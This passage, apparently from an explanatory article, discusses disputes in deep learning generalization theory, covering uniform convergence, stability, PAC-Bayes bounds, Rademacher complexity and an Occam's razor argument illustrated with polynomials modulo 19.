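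A held-out validation set avoids the problem because it measures the error on fresh data, but it doesn't explain the result or predict it before training. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks should state which distributions or algorithms it applies to. They concede that others may interpret their theorems differently, for example by arguing that a bound can be useful without being tight in every case. The photographs in their example have arbitrary labels, which a network trained on real photographs does not face.

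### The dispute in 2026

Current papers still disagree about what should replace uniform convergence. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls uniform convergence bounds vacuous at practical scale. Algorithmic stability explained why regularisation works on convex problems, but the paper objects that the standard version of stability requires a single bound on the slope of the loss, which is not available for networks. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) says stability bounds can be vacuous exactly when a network fits its data perfectly. It argues that a theorem is needed to separate the cases stability can explain from those it can't.

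PAC-Bayes bounds supply some of the evidence on the positive side. In one version, for losses between 0 and 1, let $\pi$ be a distribution over predictors that the learner fixes in advance and $\rho$ the distribution it ends up with. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss of a predictor drawn from $\rho$ exceeds its average loss on the sample by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

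where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$ measures how far $\rho$ has moved from $\pi$. For 60,000 examples and a divergence of 5,000, the bound is about 20 percentage points, however many weights the network has. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds of this kind that were not vacuous, for networks whose weights are random.

These results usually concern a modified network with random or compressed weights, not the one that SGD produced. Nagarajan and Kolter suggested that the modification removes the small distortions near the training data that make uniform convergence fail. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* also objects that the divergence is small enough at practical scale only if one tunes $\pi$ along the training path. Such a bound then depends on the details of training that it was meant to summarise.

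Ebtekar and colleagues argue that even a tight uniform convergence bound would explain only why the error on new data is close to the training error, not why the training error is low. They illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19. The functions $x$ and $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ both fit the examples $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$, but at $x=0$ the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 9. The first belongs to the class of functions $a_1x+a_0$ and the second to the class $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$. Each class has 361 members, so a bound that depends on the number of members is the same for both.

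The same is true of Rademacher complexity for real-valued predictors. Adding a fixed function to every member of a class leaves its complexity unchanged, because the random signs in the definition average to zero. Uniform convergence is therefore a reason to prefer small classes, but not to prefer one small class to another. Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring functions that short computer programs can produce using everything the learner already has access to. The ideal form of this preference is not computable, though they see some evidence that the strongest AI systems approximate it.

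*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* finds more value in the bound on the gap, at least in binary classification, because it lets a learner discover that it chose a poor class. If every member's training error is close to its true error, a high training error for the best-fitting member means that every member has a high true error. In the example modulo 19, suppose the true function is $x$ and the learner chose the cubic class. The learner may not notice the mistake with three examples, but no member of that class fits four examples at different points, because a cubic polynomial has at most three roots modulo 19.
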